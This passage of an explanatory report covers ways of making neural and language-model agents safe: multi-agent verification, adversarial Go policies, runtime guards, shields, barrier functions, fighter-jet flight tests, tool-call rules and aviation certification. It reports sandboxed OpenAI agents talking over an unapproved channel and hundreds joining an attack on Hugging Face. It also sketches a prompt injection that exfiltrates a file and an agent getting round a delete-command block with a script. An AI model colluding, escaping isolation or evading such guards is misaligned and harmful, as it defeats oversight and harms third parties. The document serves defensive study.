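The case is also unusually favourable to neural networks. Each network has only 300 hidden units and five inputs with clear physical meanings, and good equations describe how the aircraft move. Even so, the first proofs about single decisions took days, and attempting to prove the whole system safe revealed collisions instead. A network that takes camera images has thousands of inputs, so neither the grid search nor the division into boxes would be practical.

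The networks were also trained to imitate a table. Katz and colleagues could therefore recognise a wrong answer, and the mixed design uses the table as its fallback. An agent trained from reward usually has no such reference, because people tend to use this method when they can't write down or calculate the right action themselves.

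## What changes when many neural agents act together?

Suppose two delivery robots, A and B, meet in a narrow corridor. Each can keep to its own left or its own right. If they choose the same side they pass, and otherwise they collide:

| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps left | Pass | Collide |
| A keeps right | Collide | Pass |

Whether either choice is safe for A depends on what B chooses. An engineer who wants to prove A safe therefore has to treat B, and whatever determines B's choice, as part of A's environment. If B is a neural agent, that includes B's weights, so the proof about A no longer holds once B's developer retrains B, even if A hasn't changed.

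State explosion gets worse too. If one robot can be in 1,000 different states, ten robots have 10³⁰ joint states.

Programmed agents have both of these problems, as the convoy and TCAS II examples showed. But people who program agents can agree on a convention and write it down. For example, the Rules of the Air require two aircraft approaching head-on to turn right, so an engineer can try to prove that an aircraft is safe alongside any other that follows this rule.

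Robots that learn together also need a convention, but nobody writes it. One pair might learn to keep left and another to keep right. Each pair passes every test, but if a building's owner buys one robot from each, the two collide whenever they meet. This is partner shift, a change in the agents that an agent has to deal with. Hand-written programs from two companies could clash in the same way, but someone who read both would find the conflict. The developer of a neural agent has to test it with unfamiliar partners, and learns only how it behaves with the partners tested.

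### What a coalition can bring about

In the neural-symbolic model of Akintunde and colleagues, each agent has a private state, such as an aircraft's climb rate, and a percept, which is its network's latest output. A programmed rule lists the actions that the agent may take. At each step:

1. Every agent picks one of its permitted actions, and they all act at once.
2. The private states and the environment change, depending on what everyone did.
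3. Each agent's network produces a new percept.

Because the rule can permit several actions, an engineer can ask what some of the agents could achieve by choosing well. Akintunde and colleagues call such a group a coalition, Γ, and write

⟪Γ⟫Xᵏ φ

for "Γ can bring about φ at step k". With one step, this means that Γ has a choice of actions that leads to φ whatever the other agents do. With more steps, Γ chooses again each time, and each choice has to work whatever the others do next.

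In the corridor, ⟪A⟫X(pass) is false, because each of A's choices fails against one of B's. ⟪A, B⟫X(pass) is true, because A and B can both keep left. ⟦B⟧X(pass) is also true. It means that whatever B does, A has a reply that works, but A could only use that reply if it knew B's choice before making its own.

A coalition claim therefore means only that the robots *can* pass each other, not that they will. Even a claim about one agent can overstate what the agent can do, because the definition lets the agent's choice depend on the state of the whole system, including parts the agent can't observe. Suppose a pilot should climb if the other aircraft is descending and descend if it is climbing, but can't tell which it is doing. The pilot has to guess, but the formula is still true because a correct response exists in each case.

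Akintunde and colleagues tested the method on two aircraft, each with its own set of VerticalCAS networks. The aircraft started less than 100 feet apart vertically, with one descending and the other climbing at 5 feet per second. Among other questions, they checked whether the first pilot can get the aircraft more than 100 feet apart after k seconds.

Each second, each pilot can choose between two permitted responses, which makes four joint responses a second and 1,024 possible sequences over five seconds. When the first aircraft started about 50 or 90 feet below the other, so that they were already moving apart, the fastest method took under 10 seconds to answer every question covering up to five seconds of flight. When it started about 30 feet above the other or 10 feet below, no method could answer the question covering four seconds of flight within an hour.

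### A colony that needs a guard

The number of agents in these examples is fixed in advance. For a robot swarm, an engineer would like a result that holds for any number of agents. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, by Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, develops a method for obtaining such results and tries it on a small game about guarding a colony.

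Each agent has a health from 0 to 4 and starts at 3. At every step it guards or rests:

- Guarding costs 2 points.
- Resting gains 1 point if somebody is guarding.
- If nobody is guarding, everyone loses 3 points.

An agent whose health reaches 0 dies. A network with two hidden layers of four units receives the agent's health and scores the two actions, and these scores determine whether the agent volunteers. The programmed part lets a volunteer either guard or rest, while the others can only rest. During training, four agents played the game with the same network, so each learned alongside copies of itself.

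Kouvaros and colleagues asked whether two agents can both still be alive after k steps. If the colony consists only of those two, they cannot both survive three steps. Their best start is for one to guard on the first step, leaving them with 1 and 4 points, and the other on the second, leaving them with 2 each. On the third step, any agent that guards dies, and if neither guards, both die. This follows from the rules alone, so no network or program could do better.

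With three agents, A, B and C, they can take turns:

| Step | Guard | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | C | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | A | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | B | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | A | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | C | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | B | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Step 6 has the same values as step 3, so the agents could repeat these steps forever, provided the network volunteers at healths of 3 and 4. Three agents are enough because, with one guard among n agents, the colony's total health changes by at most (n − 1) − 2 = n − 3 per step. Two agents therefore lose at least one point in total at every step, while three can keep their total constant.

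Kouvaros and colleagues verified up to five steps and found that the emergence threshold for survival over three, four or five steps is three, meaning that the property holds for every colony of three or more agents. The result carries over to larger colonies because an agent's health depends on whether anyone guarded, not on how many did. A fourth agent can copy C at every step without affecting A or B.

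The same fact lets a tool represent a crowd of any size by recording which health values at least one agent has, instead of tracking each agent. Every agent starts with 3 points, so the set is {3}. If some guard and some rest, the set becomes {1, 4}. If some of those with 4 points then guard while everyone else rests, it becomes {2, 4}.

To check that a claim about A and B holds on every run, the tool analyses them once with this crowd and once without it, which covers every possible colony. To check that some run with a given property exists, it must also compute how many individual agents are enough to reproduce everything the crowd could do to A and B. For runs of three to five steps that number was three, so checking colonies of two and three agents settled the question for all sizes.

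The threshold means only that survival is possible. Kouvaros and colleagues also checked whether agents survive on *every* run, and found that this fails after a single step, for any number of agents. Volunteers may rest, and if they all do, everyone's health falls from 3 to 0. The positive result is a coalition claim like the one about the robots in the corridor. To guarantee survival, an engineer would have to add something like the rota in the table to the programmed part, then verify the system again.

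Kouvaros and colleagues also timed the check on larger colonies, to show what happens without the shortcut:

| Agents | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09 s | 1.46 s | 5.49 s | 61.47 s |
| 3 | 0.30 s or less* | 0.30 s | 0.52 s | 133.28 s |
| 4 | 0.53 s | 1.19 s | 2.31 s | 4.28 s |
| 5 | 1.15 s | 3.41 s | 17.74 s | 95.83 s |
| 6 | 5.09 s | 17.58 s | over 1 h | over 1 h |

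(* The exact time was 0.13 seconds.)

The times don't rise steadily, probably because a solver that is looking for one surviving run sometimes finds it early.

This setup is much simpler than a real swarm. Six agents with five possible healths have at most 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations of health, and a table with five entries could replace the network. An ordinary search through those combinations should be quick, so the timeouts come from using a method built for networks with continuous inputs, which no such table can replace. The shortcut also requires identical agents that can't count or recognise one another. A fleet of delivery robots would probably include several software versions, and a robot would need to know how many others were in its way.

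### Checking agents in pairs

Because a collision involves only two agents, one approach is to check a group one pair at a time. Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett (2024) do this in *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies* by working backwards from collisions.

They give an example of how working forwards can fail. An agent approaches a stationary one and may pass it on either side. A tool that stores the moving agent's possible positions as one convex shape, with no dents or holes, has to include the space between the two paths, where the stationary agent is. The tool therefore can't rule out a collision, even though none ever happens.

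Dong and colleagues instead record one agent's position relative to the other. A MILP solver calculates a region containing every relative position from which the two networks could cause a collision at the next step. If every position in this region already counts as a collision, two agents that start apart will never collide. "Not in collision" is then an inductive invariant, like the ones used for single agents.

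They applied the method to two networks trained on a million examples to imitate a hand-written avoidance rule. The networks matched the rule closely on average, but the analysis, which took about 11 seconds, could not verify that they were safe everywhere. The danger was greatest where the agents' routes to their goals crossed. The test allowed errors in measured position as large as an agent's radius, so the original rule might also fail under these conditions.

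With ten agents, there are 45 pairs to check, and each took about 320 seconds. Checking them one after another would take about four hours, or a little over five minutes if all were checked at once. Nobody had trained these ten agents to avoid each other. The experiment shows that the calculation is feasible for ten small networks, but it doesn't show that ten neural agents can share a space safely.

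Checking agents in pairs also works for only some requirements. "Somebody must be guarding" depends on the whole colony, and no set of claims about pairs can prove it. A pairwise proof would also miss a case where three robots had all stopped to let each other pass.

Two newer methods replace part of the proof with sampling. In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) studied pairs of agents with memory that have to push a box together. Each agent is required to push when it is in front of the box. The researchers sampled the memory contents that an agent could plausibly have at that point, and estimated that it would do something else 1.18 per cent of the time on a 10 by 10 grid and 1.73 per cent of the time on a 20 by 20 grid.

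The error margins, at 99 per cent confidence, were 1.76 and 2.12 percentage points. Both are larger than the estimates, so the true rates could be close to zero or as high as about 3 and 4 per cent. Marzari and Marchesini also check each agent separately and define the group's result as that of its worst member. But if two agents each fail in 1.7 per cent of cases, the share of cases in which at least one fails could be as high as 3.4 per cent.

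In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) study agents that learn to send each other messages. They train readable decision trees to imitate the networks, prove safety properties of the trees, then run the original networks to test whether the properties hold there too. The results for the trees and the networks differed by less than 0.6 percentage points. The proof covers only the trees, and a gap of 0.6 points would allow several failures in a thousand cases.

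### Opponents that look for a weakness

The robot in the corridor met an unfamiliar partner by accident, but an opponent can also search for behaviour that an agent handles badly. The best evidence of what such a search can achieve comes from the board game Go.

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes networks trained solely to beat it, using less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. These networks won more than 97 per cent of their games against KataGo at superhuman strength, but they lose to amateurs.

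In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. The most effective adversaries exploited the fact that KataGo misjudges groups that form a closed loop and so fails to defend them until it is too late. KataGo's strong average results did not reveal this mistake, because the positions these adversaries create seldom arise when KataGo plays itself.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences by training new adversaries against each defended program. The table shows how much the defender searched per move, measured in "visits". About 64 visits are enough for KataGo to be superhuman.

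| Defence | New attack | Visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on positions from known attacks (December 2023 version) | Tricks the program into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| The same, with more such training (May 2024 version) | Loop | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | Loop, from the last round's adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same | Loop, from a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
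| A different network design, the vision transformer | Loop | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped the programs beat the attacks they had trained against, and the adversary that won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits won only 4 per cent at 4,096. But each defence failed against some newly trained adversary, often one that took far less compute to train than the defender. Beating a known attack is therefore weak evidence that a program will beat the next one. The attackers had a considerable advantage, though, because they could run the defender's network as often as they liked while it stayed the same. An operator who kept the network private and updated it often would be harder to attack.

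A hand-written Go program could also misjudge loops, but an engineer could correct the function that decides whether a group is safe. KataGo's developer could only add training examples, and the network still misjudged slightly different loops that Tseng and colleagues say humans handle easily.

The transformer result suggests that the original network design was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely explanation, though they didn't test it directly. An agent that plays only against an opponent with the same strengths and reasoning may never explore the positions where both are weak. If they are right, the attacks are an extreme case of partner shift, and agents like those in the guarding game, which also learned alongside their own copies, could have similar weaknesses.

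One response is to vary an agent's partners. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MAESTRO, which trains agents for two-player games by choosing the environment and the other player together. It also describes MADRID, which searches for situations where a policy fails, and does so without training an adversary. Both should expose more weaknesses before deployment, but neither guarantees how an agent will behave with partners or in situations that the method didn't try.

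### When agents that should be separate are not

Developers often run many copies of a language-model agent at once, each on its own task. If the copies can't affect one another, evidence about one agent working alone applies to each of them, and the group needs no separate analysis. This makes isolation a valuable assumption in a safety argument.

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated through a channel that nobody had approved, although they ran in separate sandboxes, meaning closed-off computing environments. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation of these agents by METR and Redwood Research. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR reported on 26 August that there were more than 70,000 messages and that about 700 agents took part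 in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, but the scale alone means the agents can't be treated as separate.

Suppose each of 1,200 isolated agents independently had a 1 per cent chance of joining an attack. On average, 12 would join, and the chance of 700 joining would be negligible. Once agents can read each other's messages, their choices are no longer independent, and testing one agent alone does little to predict what it will do after hearing from hundreds of others.

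A programmed agent can send a message only if its code contains an instruction to do so, and a reviewer can search for such instructions. A language-model agent can attempt anything its tools allow, so keeping it isolated from other agents depends on the software around it. Engineers can read and test that software like any ordinary program, but a single gap in it can let all the agents communicate at once.

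## Can a programmed component carry the safety claim for a neural agent?

The sandbox around a language-model agent is ordinary software, and engineers can protect cars and aircraft controlled by neural networks in a similar way. The network chooses each action, and a small programmed component called a runtime guard checks it and replaces it if it is dangerous. The safety argument then concerns the guard, which may be short enough to prove correct.

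### The Simplex pattern

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller, a backup controller that keeps the system safe, and a decision module that monitors the system and switches between them. With a neural agent as the high-performance controller, each decision goes as follows:

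1. The network proposes an action.
2. The decision module works out every state that the action could lead to before the next decision.
3. If the backup could still keep the system safe from all of those states, the action goes ahead.
4. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

The design is sound only if it switches to the backup while the backup can still recover. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as recoverable if it is safe and the backup, starting from that state, keeps the system in recoverable states from then on.

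Take a car at 20 metres per second whose network makes a decision every half second. The backup brakes at 5 metres per second squared, which stops the car in 40 metres. Each action the network might propose uses up some distance, and also changes the speed from which the backup would have to stop:

| Proposed action | Distance covered in half a second (m) | Speed afterwards (m/s) | Distance to stop from there (m) | Total (m) |
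|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 10.25 | 21 | 44.1 | 54.35 |
| Hold speed | 10 | 20 | 40 | 50 |
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 9.75 | 19 | 36.1 | 45.85 |

When an obstacle is 52 metres away, the decision module lets the network hold the car's speed but not accelerate. If the module intervened only once the obstacle was 30 metres away, the car would hit it at 10 metres per second, even with perfect sensors and brakes.

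The safety proof is short because the recoverable states form an inductive invariant. Neither the actions the module passes nor those of the backup can take the car out of these states. The proof doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it still holds after developers retrain the network.

Engineers also have to decide when the network gets control back. Suppose that at exactly 50 metres the network proposes to hold speed, but the module requires more than 50 metres to allow it. If the backup then keeps control, the car stops 10 metres short. If the module returns control as soon as it safely can, the network regains it after half a second, holds speed for another 8.75 metres, and loses it again. The car then stops 1.25 metres short, which is also safe but less comfortable. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, note that the backup traditionally stays in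 control forever. Their version returns control to the network and can retrain it during operation to behave more safely.

Full braking is an easy backup to verify, but an aircraft surrounded by others has no equivalent. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, therefore check the backup's output as it runs. The backup supplies a complete plan to follow the network's next action, and the action goes ahead only if a program confirms that the plan is safe. Otherwise the system follows the last plan that passed. A poor backup then makes the system less useful but not less safe, so the backup can be a neural network too. In one case study, a system using neural networks provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16s, even though the networks sometimes output unsafe commands.

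### Shields calculated from a requirement

Engineers can also have a computer work out what the guard should allow. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues calculate a guard, which they call a shield, from a requirement in temporal logic and a rough model of the environment.

One of their examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and 1 to 2 litres flow in while a valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve has to stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear. The calculation has four steps:

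1. Translate the requirement into a machine with finitely many states, which record things like how recently the valve moved.
2. Combine it with the model of the tank. This gives a game with 602 states between the agent and the environment.
3. Remove every state from which the environment could force a violation whatever the agent did.
4. In each remaining state, allow exactly those actions that are certain to lead to another remaining state.

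The resulting shield prevents the valve from being opened when the level is above 93 litres. An open valve may let in 6 litres before it can close, so from 94 litres the level could reach 100. The shield therefore acts three seconds before the level could reach 100 litres, and no engineer had to work out the threshold.

A shield can sit before the agent and give it a list of allowed actions, or sit after the agent and replace unsafe ones. A shield placed after the agent works with a network that is already trained. But if developers also use it during training, the agent may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, because the shield always replaces them. Alshiekh and colleagues say a shield used this way has to stay in place after training.

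A shield forbids an action only if, according to the model, it could lead to a violation. This can still leave the network with few choices. On the nine-tile FrozenLake grid, a shield against holes would allow only one direction on each of the four tiles beside a hole. The network would have a free choice only on tiles 1 and 5 before reaching the goal. The shield would not make the agent reach the goal, because it enforces only the safety requirement.

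### Barrier functions

Switching abruptly to full braking is uncomfortable, and in a fast aircraft it can be disruptive. A barrier function lets a guard intervene gradually. It is a function h of the system's state that is zero or more in the states where the guard must keep the system, and for each of those states some available action must satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. The inequality limits how fast the margin h can shrink. When h is large it may fall quickly, but at zero it may not fall at all. If the guard enforces this continuously, h never drops below its starting value times e^(−αt), so it can't become negative.

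For the braking car, let h be the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance:

h = d − v²/(2b)

If the car brakes at a, then d falls at the rate v and v falls at the rate a, so

dh/dt = −v + va/b

Putting this into the inequality gives

a ≥ b(1 − αh/v)

With v = 20, b = 5 and α = 1 per second, the guard requires:

| Distance to obstacle (m) | Margin h (m) | Least braking allowed (m/s²) |
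|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 0 |
| 50 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 44 | 4 | 4 |
| 40 | 0 | 5 |

If the network proposes braking at 1 metre per second squared from 50 metres, the guard raises this to 2.5, the nearest allowed value. Doubling α would let the car hold its speed at that distance, but the guard would have to increase the braking more sharply later. A real guard acts at intervals, so it needs extra margin to cover the time between updates.

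### Learned agents in a fighter jet

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experiments. Developers working for DARPA, a US defence research agency, first loaded learned agents into it in December 2022, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). In September 2023, agents flew it in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, according to Kohler's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024).

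The Air Current describes the aircraft's guard as a system of "safety trips" that monitors over 200 limits and was proven in the late 1990s, before the agents existed. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot. This is the Simplex pattern with a person as the last part of the backup.

The team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights but did not change the safety trips. The school's chief test pilot told The Air Current that every test was "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying. A safety argument that depended on the agents' weights would have needed new evidence each time the agents changed.

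Defense News (2024) reports that the safety pilots never had to take over. But even if the 21 flights were independent trials, this record would only support an upper bound of about 13 per cent on the chance of a takeover per flight, and the software kept changing between flights. Sources disagree about the count. DefenseScoop (2024) gives 21 flights in total up to September 2023, while Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* gives 21 before the dogfights began. The record also covers only takeovers by the pilots, not automatic safety trips.

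Officials withheld the win and loss figures, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024), so the flights don't show how well the agents fought or how much the safeguards limited their performance. The flights do show that people could test unproven agents in a fast jet without an accident.

A guard that enforces limits doesn't make an agent's behaviour sensible within those limits. In 2025, other agents flew the X-62A to practise evading simulated missiles, and the crew took over whenever an agent exceeded its safety parameters. Aerospace America describes an agent that was trying to turn left but banked right and pushed the nose down, leaving the crew floating out of their seats.

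In September 2024, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a guard based on barrier functions on the same aircraft. It simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, to calculate the margin h that the aircraft would have if it turned back now. It then sends the controls a mixture:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−βh)

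Here β sets how early the guard acts. The backup supplies 5 per cent of the command when βh is 3 and all of it at the boundary, where h is 0.

The pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The team counts all 14 test points as successes, and the aircraft stayed inside its altitude and position limits. However, the measured g-force overshot its limits by fractions of a g, because the guard restricted only the commanded g-force and its model of the controls was too simple. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, and the guard intervened relatively far from the altitude floor.

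These flights tested the guard with a human pilot, not a neural agent. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) combines a barrier-function guard with a neural flight controller on a detailed model of the X-62A, but only in simulation.

A simpler guard has gaps that matter more when the agent is a neural network. In July 2023, learned agents flew the XQ-58A, a large uncrewed aircraft. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes a hazard analysis that assumed the agent "could do anything at any time". One safeguard clipped each command to a permitted range. The analysis found that clipping wouldn't stop dangerous combinations of commands, or a series of in-range commands that made the aircraft swing more and more widely.

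Another safeguard switched the agent off if the aircraft exceeded speed or altitude limits. The team couldn't easily change those limits, so they could test the safeguard only by flying the aircraft to them. The remote pilot also had no direct indication of whether the agent was in control. Bowers and Thomas conclude that the safeguards were effective but imperfect, and that changes to test procedures could cover the gaps.

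### Replacing the network with a readable program

A different approach keeps the network out of the finished system. Developers train a network, use it to teach a small program, and deploy the program. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) do this with decision trees in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. Their method, VIPER, works in rounds:

1. Run the current tree in the environment and record the states it reaches. (In the first round, run the network.)
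2. Ask the network which action it would take in each of those states.
3. Train a new tree on all the examples so far, giving more weight to states where a wrong action would be costly.
4. After the last round, keep the tree that performs best.

Running the tree matters because its small mistakes lead to states the network would have avoided, and the tree needs to learn what to do there. The weights matter because most of a drive is uneventful, so a tree that agreed with the network in 99 per cent of states could still disagree in the 1 per cent just before a collision.

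Bastani and colleagues extracted a decision tree for a simplified version of the video game Pong and proved that it never loses. They also proved that a tree for the cart-and-pole problem is stable, and that one for a fuller version of Pong resists small changes to its input. In all three tasks the trees performed as well as the networks. But these agents received the state as a few numbers instead of an image, and a tree that branches on the brightness of single pixels would be no easier to understand than a network.

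In the braking car example, a loss can arise because an ordinary decision tree compares one quantity at a time with a fixed number, so it can only approximate the curve of stopping distances with steps. If one step covers all speeds from 10 to 20 metres per second, a safe tree has to brake at 50 metres across that whole range, even though 17.6 metres would be enough at 11 metres per second. Adding steps wastes less distance but makes the tree longer to read.

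A proof about the tree applies to the system only if developers deploy the tree. If they deploy the network instead, they need to link the network to the tree with tests, as Farooq and Iqbal did.

### Guards for groups

A central guard, or shield, checks all the agents' proposed actions together, so it can block dangerous combinations and allow the rest. But *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) reports that the computation needed to build one grows exponentially with the number of agents because of state explosion, and it proposes separate shields for different parts of the state space. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that agents can then get stuck at the borders between these parts, because the shields there don't share information and reject good actions.

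Giving each agent its own guard avoids the large calculation but creates a new danger. Suppose robot A in the corridor is about to keep left and robot B is about to keep right, which would make them collide. Each robot's guard detects this and switches its own robot to the other side, so they still collide. Either switch alone would have prevented the collision. A central guard would switch only one robot. TCAS II handles a similar problem by letting only the aircraft with the lower address start a reversal.

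A guard that makes no assumptions about the other agent can be too strict to use. In the corridor, A's guard would have to forbid both sides. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a milder example. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the combination (1, 1) is unsafe. A central guard allows the other three combinations. Separate guards that must each ensure safety whatever the other agent does allow only (0, 0), even if (1, 0) would give the team the highest reward.

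Their solution is a contract, in which each agent's guard enforces a promise that the others can rely on. If the second agent's guard always keeps that agent at 0, the first agent may choose 1. In the game Pressure Plate, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs through. The runner's guard can let it cross if the other guards enforce a promise that their agents will stay on the plates. Without that promise, the guard has to keep the runner away from the doors in case another agent steps off.

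A program checks all the promises together before training, since each may depend on the others. The agents then learn which of the approved contracts earns the most reward. In tests where guards without promises were possible, agents with contracts earned more than agents with those guards and came close to the central guard's results. In three of the six environments, no set of independent guards could enforce the full requirement. Like the Rules of the Air for pilots, a contract also makes a new partner safe if its guard keeps the same promise, whatever its network has learned.

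### Rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, such as a program that sends email or runs a command. This gives engineers a natural place for a guard. Before each call, ordinary code reads the tool's name and the arguments, and decides whether to let the call through. A made-up rule might read:

```
before send_email   if recipient not in address_book   do ask_user
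```

The rule has almost the same form as a BDI plan, and a reviewer can read it in the same way. Unlike the instruction in a prompt, it doesn't depend on the weights. If the check runs before every call, no wording in an email can make the agent skip it.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) built *AgentSpec*, a language for writing rules with this structure. They report that the rules prevented unsafe execution in over 90 per cent of cases with code-writing agents and added only milliseconds of delay. Rules written by a language model identified 87 per cent of the risky code. These results depend on which risks the tests include, and an attacker who knows the rules can look for something they don't cover.

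Rules that check only the current call don't account for where its contents came from. An agent might read a web page that contains hidden instructions, then send a private file to an approved address that the attacker can read. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a system called CaMeL. It uses the user's request to fix the sequence of operations before the agent reads any untrusted text, then tracks where each piece of data came from and where it may go. On a standard set of tasks, CaMeL completed 77 per cent with a security guarantee, while an undefended agent completed 84 per cent. The guarantee covers only the flow of data, so the agent can still summarise a document wrongly.

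A rule can refer only to things a program can test. For example, it can check who an email is addressed to, but not whether the email is misleading. Even a simple prohibition is hard to enforce by checking the text of the agent's commands. If a rule blocks the usual command for deleting files, the agent can write a short script that deletes them another way. Restricting the agent's operating system permissions is more reliable, because the restriction applies to the deletion itself.

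There is also no good equivalent of the recoverable set. A car can brake until it stops, but an agent can't take back an email, and stopping halfway through a bank transfer or a database change may be worse than finishing. Checking each call separately has the same weakness as clipping each command to the XQ-58A. For example, a thousand agents could each make an acceptable number of requests to a website and together bring it down.

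### What the guard depends on

A guard's safety proof may not hold in practice if the model behind it is wrong. In the Simplex example, the decision module assumes that the car can brake at 5 metres per second squared. If a wet road allows only 4, the car needs 50 metres to stop. At 59 metres from the obstacle, the module would still let the network hold the car's speed for another half second. That would leave 49 metres for braking, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 3 metres per second.

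An engineer could make the module assume 4 instead, but the car would then brake 10 metres earlier than necessary on every dry road. To cover ice, where braking might fall to 1, the module would have to require a gap of 210 metres at 20 metres per second, which is impractical in most traffic. A better option is to estimate the road's grip while driving, but the proof then depends on that estimate.

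The guard also needs a distance measurement. If it uses the same camera and perception network as the agent, and the network misses a parked car, the guard will approve the action that causes the crash. A separate radar helps as long as it doesn't fail in the same conditions. If the radar's error never exceeds 5 metres, the guard can subtract 5 metres from each reading and keep its guarantee, though the car will brake unnecessarily more often.

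Finally, the safety argument has to cover the computer and operating system that run the guard. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the Simplex guarantee holds only if the backup and the decision module execute correctly in every control cycle. An operating system fault that crashes either one can make the vehicle unsafe even if the guard's own code is correct.

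## What do regulators accept in place of readable code?

A safety argument can rely on a guard only where someone can define a safe fallback. For other neural systems, aviation regulators are starting to accept evidence about how developers trained and tested the network, though so far only for less critical functions. Road authorities look mainly at how the whole vehicle behaves and at the manufacturer's argument that it is safe.

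### Learning assurance, step by step

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach learning assurance. As Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain, the aim is to find and correct errors in the learning process, so that the network meets its requirements and also copes with inputs it wasn't trained on. (All three work for aerospace manufacturers.)

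Engineers usually draw the development of aircraft software as a V, running down from requirements to code and back up through tests. EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021) describes a W, with extra steps for data and training. Daedalean makes camera systems that spot other aircraft, and a made-up system of that kind shows what each step involves.

**1. The developer defines the operating domain** by listing the conditions in which the network has to work, such as light, visibility, and distance to the other aircraft. This list replaces the readable conditions in a program, which show a reviewer when each rule applies. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA gives developers no further guidance on how to define a domain, and proposes standard tables for doing so.

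**2. The developer sets requirements for the data.** The data replaces the detailed requirements that engineers would normally trace code to. The developer specifies how accurate the labels must be and which conditions the images must cover, then checks the data against both.

Complete coverage is hard to achieve. If the domain has five conditions with four levels each, there are 1,024 combinations. Spreading 10,000 test images evenly would give about ten for each. Ten images without a miss only support an upper bound of 26 per cent on the miss rate for that combination. The developer therefore has to argue that many combinations don't need separate evidence.

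**3. Training controls.** The developer records the data, settings and software behind each version of the model so that an auditor can trace how it was made. These records replace the change history of source code and a small part of code review. For example, an auditor can establish that two versions were trained identically except for 500 added images, but can't tell from the records what those images changed in the model.

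A developer who argues that the training process reliably produces a safe model must also show that the training tools are trustworthy. Bezzecchi and colleagues say EASA prefers developers to rely on those tools as little as possible and focus on the finished model.

**4. The developer verifies the trained model** by testing it on separate data, checking how it responds to small changes and abnormal conditions, and calculating how far its performance should carry over to new inputs. These checks replace code review and structural coverage.

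A simple version of the calculation uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics. With n independent test images from the operating domain, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

true error rate ≤ test error rate + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

For 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 1.2 percentage points, so a miss rate of 2 per cent in the test supports a claim that the miss rate in service is at most 3.2 per cent. Reducing the margin to 0.1 percentage points would take about 1.5 million images. The formula doesn't work for the training images, because training adjusted the weights to fit them.

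EASA also expects developers to explain the model's outputs, for example with heat maps that show which parts of an image influenced the result. If they can't explain the model fully, they have to add other safety measures.

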